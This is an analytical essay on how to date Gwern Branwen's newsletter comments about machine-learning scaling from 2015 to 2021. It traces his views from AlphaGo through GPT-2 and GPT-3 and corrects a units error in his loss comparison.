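# Gwern's newsletter as a dated record of expectations about scaling in machine learning, 2015–2021

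## What the newsletter is and how to date its claims

The Gwern.net newsletter is a monthly list of annotated links by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer usually known as Gwern. Its comments on machine learning cover the years when neural networks went from one of several promising techniques to the centre of the field. People tend to remember having expected what happened, but later readers can check those memories against comments with a firm date.

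Gwern, supported by readers' donations, publishes long essays on gwern.net about subjects including statistics, psychology, genetics and AI. The newsletter began as a companion to the site, telling subscribers what was new there and what Gwern had been reading. The source file of Gwern's *May 2020 News* (2020) gives the newsletter's subscription page the date 2013. Substack, which hosts the page, did not open until 2017, so the date presumably refers to the newsletter rather than the page.

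The monthly issues follow a fixed plan, and *May 2020 News* is typical. It starts with Gwern's own work, which that month was a prototype model for generating anime pictures and a dataset of anime figures. It then lists links on AI, genetics, statistics, politics and religion, psychology and biology, technology, economics and fiction, followed by books and music. The AI and genetics lists are long. Later sections include a physics paper on tumbling toast, a review of decision-making in slime moulds, and the story of a man who made $250 million in counterfeit money.

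Many links have a comment in brackets, and most of the expectations appear in these comments. In the same issue Gwern linked a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who had found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, now took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012. Gwern called this "unsurprising", pointed to similar gains in linear programming, and remarked that a first prototype is never the best one. These remarks commit Gwern to the view that once somebody has built an inefficient first version, more efficient ones will follow, though they aren't worded as a forecast. A statement like this, about the future or about what would prove true, is a dated claim if its wording can be tied to a time of writing.

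After each year ended, Gwern also compiled an annual edition, which the site files as a thirteenth month. The annual editions for 2015 to 2019 each include a written overview of the year, but *2020 News* has only the heading "Overview" with nothing under it. Gwern's commentary on GPT-3, which is first in that edition's list of the year's writings, has to serve in place of an annual statement for 2020, the year the model appeared.

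### Parameters, compute, loss and scaling

Most of the relevant claims concern language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are a convenient example because they have nearly the same design but differ in size.

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Just after the GPT-3 paper came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) complained in *GPT-3* that the new model "is just a bigger GPT-2".

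Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which now contains the GPT-3 commentary, puts the compute used to train GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations. Gwern put the cost at roughly $5 million.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log *p*. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of 1/10 at every step, its loss is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

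Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings OpenAI fitted the formula

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Putting in 3,640 gives a loss of about 1.73. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%.

Gwern compares the 1.73 figure for GPT-3 with an estimate of 3.3 for GPT-2 and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss. The comparison appears to mix units, because the 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and OpenAI's scaling formulas use natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's figure would be about 2.3, and the drop in loss would be closer to a quarter than a half.

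Scaling means making models better by increasing their parameters, training data and compute. The scaling hypothesis, which Gwern came to defend after GPT-3, is the much stronger view that simple networks will develop general intelligence if they are large enough and train on enough data. GPT-3 impressed Gwern in large part because of its meta-learning, or learning how to learn. If a user typed several countries with their capitals and then one more country, GPT-3 could supply the missing capital without having been trained for that exercise. nostalgebraist thought the term "meta-learning" was misleading, partly because one graph in the GPT-3 paper showed that the first example helped but further examples added little.

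### Where the issues are

Gwern sent the newsletter through TinyLetter, a mailing service, until the list reached its limit of 5,000 subscribers in May 2020. Gwern then moved it to Substack, noting a known problem with long issues being truncated and recommending the website version.

The Substack archive of Gwern Branwen's *Gwern.net Newsletter* begins in April 2020, but its entries for April to December 2020 contain only a line or so directing readers to gwern.net. The archive has the full text of only five issues, January to May 2021, and the May issue went out on 11 June 2021. Branwen continued the newsletter on gwern.net into 2022.

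Unfortunately, the Substack archive is missing everything Gwern wrote for the newsletter in the seven months after GPT-3's release. The May 2020 entry is dated 6 June and refers readers to the website "due to extensive editing & expansion of the GPT-3 discussion". Either Gwern had heavily reworked the commentary within ten days of the GPT-3 paper, or the notice later replaced a fuller text.

### Why the date on a page is not enough

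The site's own dates can't be used to date the newsletter's claims. The *'newsletter/2020' directory* gives every 2020 issue a 2019 date, even the one about GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet announced in 2019. The source file of Gwern's *May 2020 News* has a creation date of 26 December 2019, so Gwern apparently set up the coming year's pages in advance and filled them in month by month.

A larger difficulty is that Gwern keeps editing pages after publication. The current version of *May 2020 News* links to a 2021 version of a paper, and a note on an experimental site feature mentions its later removal. Gwern has also moved the GPT-3 commentary to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, leaving a heading and a notice in its place. The issue still cites footnote 18 of that essay for a comparison of GPT-3 with human predictors. The comparison is now in footnote 20, so Gwern has probably added at least two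 notes above it since writing the reference.

The site automatically converts old sums of money into current dollars, so GPT-3's $5 million training cost now appears in the essay as $6.29 million beside the original figure. The 2020 amounts are the ones to cite as evidence of what Gwern estimated at the time.

Gwern wrote the annual editions with some knowledge of the year that followed. In *2015 News* Gwern judged that 2015 would not prove exceptional, "based on just January 2016's news" in genetics and AI. The same paragraph quotes a list of the year's advances that includes AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind announced on 27 January 2016, so the edition dates from the end of that month at the earliest. The 2016 edition reports AlphaGo's run of 60 online wins without a loss, which finished in early January 2017. Even a few weeks of hindsight matters for any remark about what the new year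 would bring.

### How to date a claim

The best evidence for the wording of a claim is a copy that left Gwern's hands at the time. After that come an archived snapshot of the page, a forum post from the period and, last, the page as it stands today. In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Check whose words they are. Gwern's brackets mix comment with quotation. The April 2021 issue contains a prediction of models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023, but it comes from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

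2. Look for an emailed or Substack copy, and use the day it went out, not the month in its title. Branwen sent the April 2021 issue on 3 June, and it links to a newspaper story from 25 May. Sometimes the text allows a closer date. The January 2021 issue counts 249 days since GPT-3, whose paper appeared on 28 May 2020. That comes to 1 February 2021, three days before the issue went out.

3. Failing that, look for an archived snapshot. It proves that the words were on the page by the day of capture. They may be older, so this gives a latest possible date.

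4. Then try forum posts from the period. A direct quotation fixes the words it quotes and nothing around them; a paraphrase fixes less. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, for instance, nostalgebraist attributes to Gwern "roughly the same argument" for GPT models leading to general AI. That is good evidence that Gwern had made the argument by then, and no evidence about how Gwern had worded it.

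5. If only the current page is left, search the passage for clues to its age and give a range.

An email in a subscriber's inbox is a more reliable record of the original text than the copy on Substack, because an author can edit a Substack post after sending it. The surviving 2021 issues look unedited, though. The April and May issues still have broken links to temporary files on Gwern's computer, which a later revision would probably have removed.

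### The GPT-3 commentary as a test

The commentary on GPT-3 is the most important text in the record and among the hardest to date. No copy of it from May or June 2020 has turned up to set beside today's version, so a direct comparison of wording is not possible. It would be a mistake to fall back on one date for the whole essay. A bibliography on the Stafforini website does so, listing Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis* under 28 May 2020, the day of the GPT-3 paper. Yet the present text plainly comes from many different times:

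| Passage in today's essay | Clue to its age | Date the clue supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's announcement attracted almost no notice | OpenAI's music model Jukebox came out "just weeks ago" | Late May or June 2020 |
| GPT-3 is unlikely to set off an arms race | Mentions the public trying GPT-3 through OpenAI's limited release | Summer 2020 or later |
| No rival has matched even Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model | "A quarter year on from GPT-3" | About the end of August 2020 |
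| No model has come near GPT-3 | Gives the date | 26 October 2020 |
| Almost no researcher will say what much larger models could do | "As of December 2020" | December 2020 |
| Networks may pass suddenly from memorising sums to doing arithmetic | Cites a review from 2021 | 2021 or later, in its present form |
| "Roughly, yes", in answer to a question about an arms race | Signed and dated editor's note | 19 October 2025 |

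Gwern marked some of these later additions openly. In the 2025 note, Gwern kept the original question and added the answer in square brackets, so readers can tell that the answer is not a forecast. The passage about arithmetic is harder to date. In it, Gwern argues that a large network first memorises examples, and that after enough of them "there may be a phase transition", meaning an abrupt change, to a general method. Gwern cites a review of learning curves by Tom Viering and Marco Loog, which was also linked in the May 2021 issue. A few lines away, that issue links to an OpenAI paper on "grokking", the finding that small networks can jump to perfect generalisation long after they have memorised their training examples.

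A reader who dates the arithmetic passage to May 2020 would credit Gwern with anticipating grokking. Gwern may have done so, and later added a new citation to an old sentence. We can't tell from the current page, so without an earlier copy it is safer to date the idea to 2021.

The exact date of the remark about an arms race matters less. Gwern wrote that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. The same sentence mentions limited public access to the model, a service that launched in July 2020 according to an appendix to the essay, so the sentence as it stands cannot belong to the first version of the commentary. But the claim was about how the field would respond over the following years, so a delay of a couple of months hardly affects its value as a forecast.

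For passages with no clue to their date, the earliest possible date is the end of May 2020 and the latest is often unknown. In the January 2021 issue, Branwen linked to a heading called "blessings of scale" inside the May 2020 page, so that part of the commentary existed in some form by 4 February 2021. The link still pointed to the newsletter, not to a separate essay. Any particular sentence under the heading may have been added later.

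If a claim is about what models would do in the mid-2020s, being unsure by several months when in 2020 it was written is tolerable. But a claim about the second half of 2020 could have been written after the events it describes, so it should not count as a forecast unless an early copy is found.

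## What Gwern expected from deep learning, 2015 to early 2020

At the start of 2016 Gwern expected deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to continue its recent run of results. In *2015 News* Gwern called the pace of progress in AI and genetics "dizzying" and judged that 2015 marked "a new normal" for both fields. As a sign of the pace, Gwern noted that year-end lists of breakthroughs had left out residual networks, a Microsoft design that let researchers train networks with hundreds of layers. Gwern had complained about one such list in *January 2016 News*.

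This was little more than an extrapolation. Gwern didn't explain why the results kept coming or single out size as a cause. The year's AI links include work on image recognition, robot control, game playing, networks with a memory, and a network that writes text one character at a time.

### 2016: AlphaGo and the pressure towards large networks

The monthly issues have surprisingly little about AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In January Gwern listed the AlphaGo paper without comment. *February 2016 News* (2016) has a similarly bare entry for PlaNet, a network that works out where a photo was taken.

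AlphaGo then beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In *March 2016 News* (2016), Gwern linked a piece on the program as an example for AI risk and added "Inside View beat Outside View 4–1". An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases have gone, while an inside view is based on the details of the particular case. Gwern presumably meant that the slow history of computer Go had been a worse guide than a look at how AlphaGo worked, though a remark this short is weak evidence of Gwern's views.

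The annual edition, Gwern's *2016 News*, is more explicit. AlphaGo had gone from a low professional level in October 2015 to world champion level a few months later, and Gwern took this to show how fast AI could advance. The same edition has an argument about the size of networks, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A network doesn't have to fit inside a skull or live on a limited number of calories, and its units don't decay as neurons do. The biological limits on brains therefore don't apply.
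2. Different tasks have information in common. A network that has learned one task has a head start on the next and needs fewer examples to learn it.
3. This creates "a lot of inherent pressure" towards large, growing networks that handle many tasks and carry over what they learn.
4. The memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most networks, holds this back. As the limit lifts, more such networks will appear.

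The argument depends mostly on the second step, that a larger network has room for more tasks and the tasks help one another. Gwern did not claim that a network would get steadily better at a single task just by growing, or that growth would lead to general intelligence. The year's links include some support for Gwern's weaker claim. Google's single translation network for many languages could translate between pairs of languages for which it had seen no example translations. The fourth step is a loose forecast, since Gwern didn't say how soon such networks would appear or how large they would be.

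Large networks were also only one of several things that excited Gwern that year. Others were external memories that a network could read and write, and networks that designed other networks using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Gwern was surprised that networks could already design other networks this way, because previous work had suggested it was years away.

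Gwern saw planning returning as a theme in reinforcement learning and wrote that there would "doubtless" be more of it in 2017. Most recent work in the field had instead been "model-free", meaning that the program learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their consequences.

Gwern was less enthusiastic about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve by competing. GANs were central to research that year, but Gwern saw no gains on any practical task and called them "a solution in search of a problem". Gwern hoped somebody would find a use for them in 2017, perhaps in planning.

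### 2017: expert iteration

By Gwern's own account the hope about planning came true within the year. Gwern, in *2017 News*, named AlphaGo Zero as the biggest breakthrough of 2017. This version of the program learned Go without any human games, using a method called expert iteration:

1. Start with a network whose parameters are random. Given a board position, it rates the possible moves and estimates who will win.
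2. Before each move, search ahead through many continuations, using the network's ratings to decide which ones to explore. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The search is the "expert".
3. Play whole games this way, with the program on both sides.
4. Train the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.
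5. Repeat with the improved network. It makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

Gwern ranked this so highly for two reasons. Expert iteration solved the severe instability of programs that learned by playing themselves, a problem since the 1990s, when researchers failed to extend the success of the backgammon program TD-Gammon to other games. It also overtook the earlier, more complicated versions of AlphaGo, which had started from human games, and did so in less time. Gwern found this "deeply humbling" because people had studied Go for two thousand years.

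Gwern called expert iteration "intriguingly general and underused" and thought it might be useful well beyond two-player games. In principle it applies to any Markov decision process, which is a problem involving a series of choices, each of which affects the situation that follows. But the search must be able to predict what each choice leads to. The rules of Go provide this information, but most real tasks have no such rules, so applying the method widely also depends on learning a good model of the environment. Gwern listed such models among the year's advances.

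If anything, the lesson of all this was that a simple method could beat an elaborate one, not that networks should be larger. Gwern was disappointed by the absence of very large networks, calling them the "one thing missing" from 2017. One possible reason, according to the edition, was that researchers outside Google were limited in what they could try reasonably quickly on their GPUs. Gwern therefore took an interest in Google's new training chips and in startups that might offer far more computing power on an ordinary researcher's budget. Gwern still held the expectation from 2016 and could attribute the delay to a shortage of hardware.

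The year's AI links also include "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gwern's only comment was that it gave the best results in machine translation. Gwern wrote much more about GANs, which had become more stable and could now turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. Gwern thought they still lacked a clear use, "but less so" than before. Gwern expected them to matter for learning from unlabelled data, but guessed they were some way from being critical to any product.

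Gwern gave deep reinforcement learning the title of the year and asked what would happen if every future year brought as much progress in it. Gwern then asked how the present would look any different if deep learning did end in a "Singularity" (runaway technological change driven by AI). The second question is not a forecast, but it shows that Gwern already took the possibility seriously.

### 2018: language, and tasks that take under a second

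Gwern's *2018 News* begins its account of AI with language. Gwern wrote that deep learning had arrived in this field because convolutions, attention and "bigger compute" had produced ever larger networks that beat the benchmarks. Convolutions and attention are ways of combining information from different parts of an input, so Gwern listed compute as a separate cause of progress alongside two improvements in design.

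Gwern commented similarly on a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to turn objects in its fingers. Gwern found "nothing really new" in the method and saw the result as another demonstration of what brute force and good engineering could do with existing techniques.

More generally, Gwern thought that deep learning was ending Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and logic are easy for computers, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, are very hard. Gwern replaced it with the rule of thumb that deep learning could now do anything a person can do with less than a second of thought. Gwern tentatively credited the rule ("I think") to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

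Older symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, could already outperform people in some domains that take much longer thought. Gwern described symbolic methods and deep learning as a pincer movement, with AlphaGo as the example because it combined networks that judged a position instantly with a search that deliberated at length. Before deep learning, symbolic methods had lacked a reliable way to turn raw data into symbols, for instance to turn a photo of a cat into a CAT that a program could reason about. Networks now provided one by turning images and other raw data into lists of numbers that capture their meaning.

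The accompanying forecast was that the one-second range "will gradually expand" as networks grow and as training methods, designs and datasets improve. Network size is listed first, but it is only one of four causes. The forecast gives no rate, so either slow or fast progress over a decade would be consistent with it.

In the same passage, Gwern also expected plenty of blue-collar jobs "for a long time to come", though increasingly bad ones. Robots were learning faster, but the machines themselves were still expensive, and a person on the minimum wage had many advantages over them.

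Gwern called self-driving cars the biggest disappointment of 2018 "by far". The 2017 edition had listed the start of Google's self-driving service in Phoenix among the year's ambitious commercial moves, and Waymo, Google's sister company, then promised a full public launch for 2018. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Gwern argued that the accident proved nothing about the best systems, because Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and the software had detected the pedestrian well in advance. But the service Waymo launched in December looked to Gwern no different from its earlier small trials. Gwern wondered whether the accident had prompted an internal review at Waymo that found the system less capable than the company had believed. "As Waymo goes, so the sector goes," Gwern concluded, and considered the future of self-driving cars much more doubtful than that of factory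 robots.

### 2019: GPT-2 and the strong connectionist thesis

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. In *February 2019 News* (2019), Gwern described it as a transformer ten times larger than earlier ones. He wrote that the raw compute had cost only about $43,000 and that OpenAI had not trained the model as far as it could go. OpenAI could afford a version a hundred times larger, he added, and it would still cost less than the company's project to play the video game Dota 2. If cost grew in proportion to size, the compute for that version would cost about $4.3 million.

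Gwern ended by asking what GPT-2, already this good, would look like "scaled further, with improvements like limited recurrency". Recurrency would let a model carry information forward from one stretch of text to the next, so the question was about a better design as well as a larger model. Still, the reasoning was much more concrete than the 2016 argument, since it concerned one particular model, what a larger one would cost, and an organisation that could pay for it.

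In *2019 News*, Gwern wrote that "the theme of 2019 was scaling" and cited GPT-2, the image generator StyleGAN, DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games without being given the rules. Gwern also mentioned "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

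Connectionism is the old idea that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units. Gwern wrote that every year it looked more as if a strong version of it was correct, and set this "strong connectionist thesis" out in one very long sentence. Taken apart, it makes these claims:

- **Simple parts.** An extremely large number of relatively simple units is enough to reach general intelligence, much as it was for evolution and the human brain.
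- **End-to-end training.** The whole network learns together from the final result. Engineers don't build separate pieces and join them up.
- **Long and varied training.** It goes on for a long time and covers many tasks in several media, such as text, images and movement.
- **Meta-learning.** Under these conditions the network finds efficient internal structures and ways of learning for itself, and keeps improving them.
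- **General abilities follow.** It learns to generalise, to reason, to set itself internal goals that stand in for the final reward, and to do new tasks from few examples or none.
- **Nothing else is necessary.** There is no need for much hand-engineering, for special modules for symbolic reasoning, or for a new kind of computer.

Gwern's evidence was that scaling kept working well past the point where critics had said size would stop helping and AI would need more elegant methods. This supports the first claims on the list reasonably well, but the later ones less. GPT-2 handled only text, StyleGAN only images and AlphaStar a single game, so none of them had trained on the wide mixture of tasks that the thesis requires. Gwern was still mostly extrapolating from "larger systems keep improving" to "a large enough system will learn to reason".

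The thesis is close to the scaling hypothesis that Gwern defended after GPT-3, but it gives no special role to predicting text. It describes a network that learns from "ultimate reward signals", which is the language of reinforcement learning. Like Gwern's 2016 argument, it involves learning many tasks. The 2016 argument was that networks would grow because of the benefits of sharing between tasks, whereas this thesis explains progress generally by size, data and compute, and treats variety of tasks as one of the things to scale up.

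In the same paragraph, Gwern called self-driving cars "a bitter mystery" and gave no reason why a field with so much money and data had not progressed the way Go and language had.

### The "What Progress?" essay

Gwern also attached an essay, "What Progress?", to the 2019 edition, looking back at what Gwern had learned over the decade. The LessWrong post *What progress* quotes the essay's passage on genetics, in which Gwern describes being convinced by a single 2013 paper. In an undated draft of the AI part, which survives on a wiki as *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern instead describes following papers for years after AlexNet and becoming convinced only "gradually".

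In the draft, Gwern attributes the change of mind to two things: networks were good at exactly the tasks at which AI had always failed, and they kept improving as they grew. Gwern came to see a "nontrivial possibility" that modified networks of simple units, combined with reinforcement learning, would scale to human-level abilities. Gwern wrote this account from memory afterwards, so it can't establish on its own when the change happened, but it agrees fairly well with the newsletters, where the idea develops over several years.

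Most of the draft is about why Gwern and nearly everyone else had ignored connectionism for so long, which Gwern blames on an "epistemic trap". When compute is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into specialised programs, so the general methods that would do best with a lot of compute do worst and lose their funding. With so little work on them, these methods go on looking useless, and anyone who says they will succeed on future computers sounds like a wishful thinker. This changes only when hardware becomes so cheap that a researcher with one GPU can get results nobody can deny. Progress then looks sudden, although better-informed researchers would have seen a gradual rise since the 1980s.

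Gwern argued that no earlier discovery could have prevented this. Researchers had invented a form of residual networks in the 1980s, for example, and it had made no difference. The right techniques might have produced impressive results on the supercomputers of the time, but finding them would have taken many failed runs on those machines, and nobody would have paid for the runs without first seeing impressive results.

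This account is plausible, but it is also convenient for someone who missed the trend, because it implies that the evidence wasn't there to see. In the draft, Gwern admitted that Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and a few others had predicted roughly what happened. Gwern also asked which graph a careful observer should have believed at the time, but couldn't name one.

### January to April 2020

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which supplied the kind of graph that Gwern had been missing. *January 2020 News* (2020) listed the paper first under the heading "Matters Of Scale". Gwern commented that language models appeared to be nowhere near their limit and that larger ones improved predictably while making better use of both compute and data. The comment ends "onwards to GPT-3?", and the question mark suggests that Gwern wrote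 it before GPT-3 appeared at the end of May.

Gwern immediately applied the paper to Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had trained it on the same text 164 times, and Gwern wrote that, by Kaplan's results, a much bigger model with far fewer passes would have done better. Meena's loss also tracked human ratings of its conversation almost exactly. Gwern suspected that loss was "ultimately a flawed metric" but allowed that models might still be far from the point where this mattered. Gwern later admitted to having doubted that scaling would go much further, and this remark is the closest thing to that doubt in the January comments.

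Another link in that issue illustrates the epistemic trap. It is a paper on programs that learn to find their way around simulated buildings. One group of researchers had trained such programs for 5 million steps and found that they did worse than classical methods, which build a map and plan a route. A second group trained them for 75 million steps and found that they did better. The new paper extended training to 2.5 billion steps, and performance did not level off before a billion, so the earlier comparisons had stopped far too soon.

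The one-line summary of *February 2020 news* (2020) again listed AI scaling first among the month's links. In *March 2020 News* (2020), Gwern asked why larger networks work better. Networks with far more parameters than they need train faster and perform better, even though they ought to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Gwern's answer, qualified with "perhaps", was that a bigger network contains more possible smaller networks, all with a bias towards simplicity, so training is more likely to find a simple one that works.

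The same issue shows how much Gwern had come to prefer simple methods. DeepMind's Agent57 had just reached the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games, a goal that researchers had pursued for years. Gwern was impressed but found the program "uncomfortably baroque", since it combined nearly every model-free technique that DeepMind had. Gwern asked whether the need for so many techniques meant that model-free learning was a dead end, and would have preferred to see the much simpler MuZero reach the benchmark with better exploration.

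Scale was still one of several AI topics in Gwern's *April 2020 News* (2020). The issue has only two links under "Matters Of Scale", one to a survey of GPU prices and one to Facebook's chatbot Blender. Gwern quotes Blender's makers, who report that the larger model did better in fewer steps. The other AI links include OpenAI's music generator Jukebox, a study of the circuits inside image classifiers, and several ways to reduce the data that reinforcement learning needs. GPT-3 was the first item under "Matters Of Scale" in *May 2020 News*.

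## GPT-3 and the case for scaling, May 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 was bigger and better than Gwern had expected. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern recalls expecting something closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion. More importantly, Gwern had thought the returns to size were starting to fall, because results from several earlier language models, including Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, seemed to show the scaling curves bending. Gwern suspected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. But GPT-3's loss fell about as far as OpenAI had predicted from its work on much smaller models.

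This doubt is compatible with the 2019 edition, in which Gwern argued that a large enough network with enough varied training would reach general intelligence. That thesis gave no timetable and didn't imply that one particular design, trained only on text, would keep improving enough to justify each large increase in cost. The doubt is harder to reconcile with Gwern's comment in January 2020 that language models appeared to be nowhere near their limit. Gwern says only that the doubt persisted "the scaling papers notwithstanding". Perhaps Gwern accepted the curves as a description of the models OpenAI had tested, but didn't trust them for a model a hundred times larger. The only evidence of the doubt is Gwern's later account, though that account is unflattering, which makes it more credible.

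In the essay, Gwern also admits to a much older mistake. When first interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, Gwern was "highly skeptical" of the people who expected intelligence to come from more computing power. Their arguments seemed to Gwern like numerology, and nobody then had a general algorithm that would improve with more compute. "I was wrong and they were right," Gwern wrote, adding that their view had looked more plausible every year since 2010. So Gwern already accepted connectionism before GPT-3, which removed a doubt about how far the existing methods could go at a price somebody would pay.

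### From predicting text to general intelligence

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis starts with a design, such as the transformer, that researchers can easily enlarge and apply to almost any data. As they train larger versions, more sophisticated behaviour should emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

For language models, the argument begins with what it takes to predict text. A network that knows nothing needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5. Learning words, and then which words tend to occur together, gets it below 3, and at about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. (These numbers are only illustrative; Gwern based them on watching small networks train.)

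After that the gains become tiny. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that doesn't understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so a perfect grasp of pronouns would lower the average loss by only about 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes about whether somebody is alive or dead, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer, affect the average even less. But Gwern estimates that people manage about 0.7 bits per character, and a network can only close the remaining gap by getting such things right. On this view, the last small improvements in loss require intelligence, because the network would need to follow causes, motives and arguments.

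It doesn't follow that a network will actually learn these things. "Neural nets are lazy", as Gwern puts it: they first pick up superficial patterns and memorised fragments, which are the quickest to learn. Here Gwern returns to the idea from March 2020 that a large network contains many smaller ones. A sub-network that memorised every sum on the internet would be enormous, so with enough data one that can really add should win. (This is the arithmetic passage that is safest to date to 2021.)

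Some of Gwern's evidence came from video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at other levels, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

The main evidence for scaling in language was GPT-3's meta-learning, which OpenAI hadn't designed in. Gwern concluded that GPT-3 had learned general methods of learning, and that GPT-2 hadn't because it was too small or hadn't trained for long enough on enough data. Gwern also quoted Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose group had seen meta-learning emerge in reinforcement learning whichever design they used. Botvinick said this happens whenever a system has a memory and trains on a series of related tasks.

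The inference from GPT-3 is weaker if nostalgebraist was right that "meta-learning" overstates what the model did with its examples. Nostalgebraist also complained that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, but for Gwern that was why it mattered. If OpenAI had changed the design as well, nobody could have credited the new abilities to size.

Gwern's remaining argument for scaling was that the scaling law still held, even though GPT-3 was far from the best model OpenAI could have built. Its design dated from 2018, it could take in only a short text at a time, and it had learned from web pages, without books or scientific papers in PDF form. Training it took only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero. Gwern therefore saw several ways to improve on it besides making it larger.

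### Gwern's reasons for doubt

Gwern called the argument about prediction "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because it felt too much like a magic trick. Theorists already had algorithms that could solve any problem in principle, given a computer bigger than the universe, and predicting text might have been just as impractical. There might not be enough text for a model to tell rare, subtle patterns from noise. Models might need to be absurdly large, or need a different design to handle abstraction. Or they might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

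Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that "apparently, it would've worked fine", which is a stronger claim than the result supports. GPT-3 showed that none of these obstacles had stopped progress up to 175 billion parameters, but one of them might still do so in larger models. A shortage of text, for instance, would matter only once models had been trained on most of the text available.

Elsewhere in the essay Gwern is more careful. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that these abilities would appear where they did, and says "I don't know" about what larger models would learn. Gwern then asks sceptics whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, though Gwern hadn't either.

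In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling, but expected much less dramatic results. People would make wonderful things with larger models, and the models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. The main disagreement is over whether a lower loss brings new kinds of ability, which a scaling law can't show because it predicts only the loss.

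### The loss calculation

Gwern used OpenAI's scaling law to estimate how far the loss might still fall below GPT-3's 1.73. For a model with 1,000 times as much compute it gives

2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.484 ≈ 1.24

That is about 28% lower than GPT-3's loss, a difference Gwern rounded to 30%. Gwern asked what another 30% reduction would bring if GPT-3 had gained so much by halving GPT-2's loss.

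The halving comes from the mixture of units noted earlier. Gwern's figure for GPT-2 is in bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms, while Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Tom Brown and colleagues, who wrote the GPT-3 paper, presented their own curve as a continuation of that work and appear to have used nats too. The table puts everything in both units:

| Model | Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
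|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | not needed here | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| 100 times GPT-3's compute | 364,000 | 1.39 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 1.80 |

(These losses are per token, a piece of text that is often several characters long, so they are not comparable with the bits per character above.)

The corrected drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is about a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's argument, because Gwern had presented the next thousandfold increase in compute as a smaller step than the last one, when the two are about the same size. The comparison is rough because GPT-2's figure is for WebText, the web pages it trained on, while GPT-3 trained on a wider mixture.

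In a footnote, Gwern extended the curve to human performance, "irresponsibly" in Gwern's own word. A few scattered benchmarks suggested that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which would put people at about 0.86 nats. According to the formula, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them. If the compute behind the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in 2027, though Gwern noted that most people expected the trend to break down. Gwern estimated that the compute would cost around $10 trillion in 2020, falling to about $1 billion in 2038 if the price of a given performance halved every 16 months.

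Because the exponent is so small, the compute requirement is very sensitive to the guess about human performance. A guess of 1.0 nats instead of 0.86 cuts the requirement from 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to about 95,000 times.

### Trillions of parameters

Gwern's nearer forecasts were less speculative. Gwern took GPT-3 as a sign that it would be "both possible and useful to head to trillions of parameters". Gwern thought this would take thousands of GPUs and perhaps $10 million to $100 million in 2020 dollars without gains in efficiency, which Gwern was sure would come.

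The budget looks about right for the smaller of these models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $29 million with the same amount of text. One with 10 trillion would cost about $290 million and would need the efficiency gains to fit the budget.

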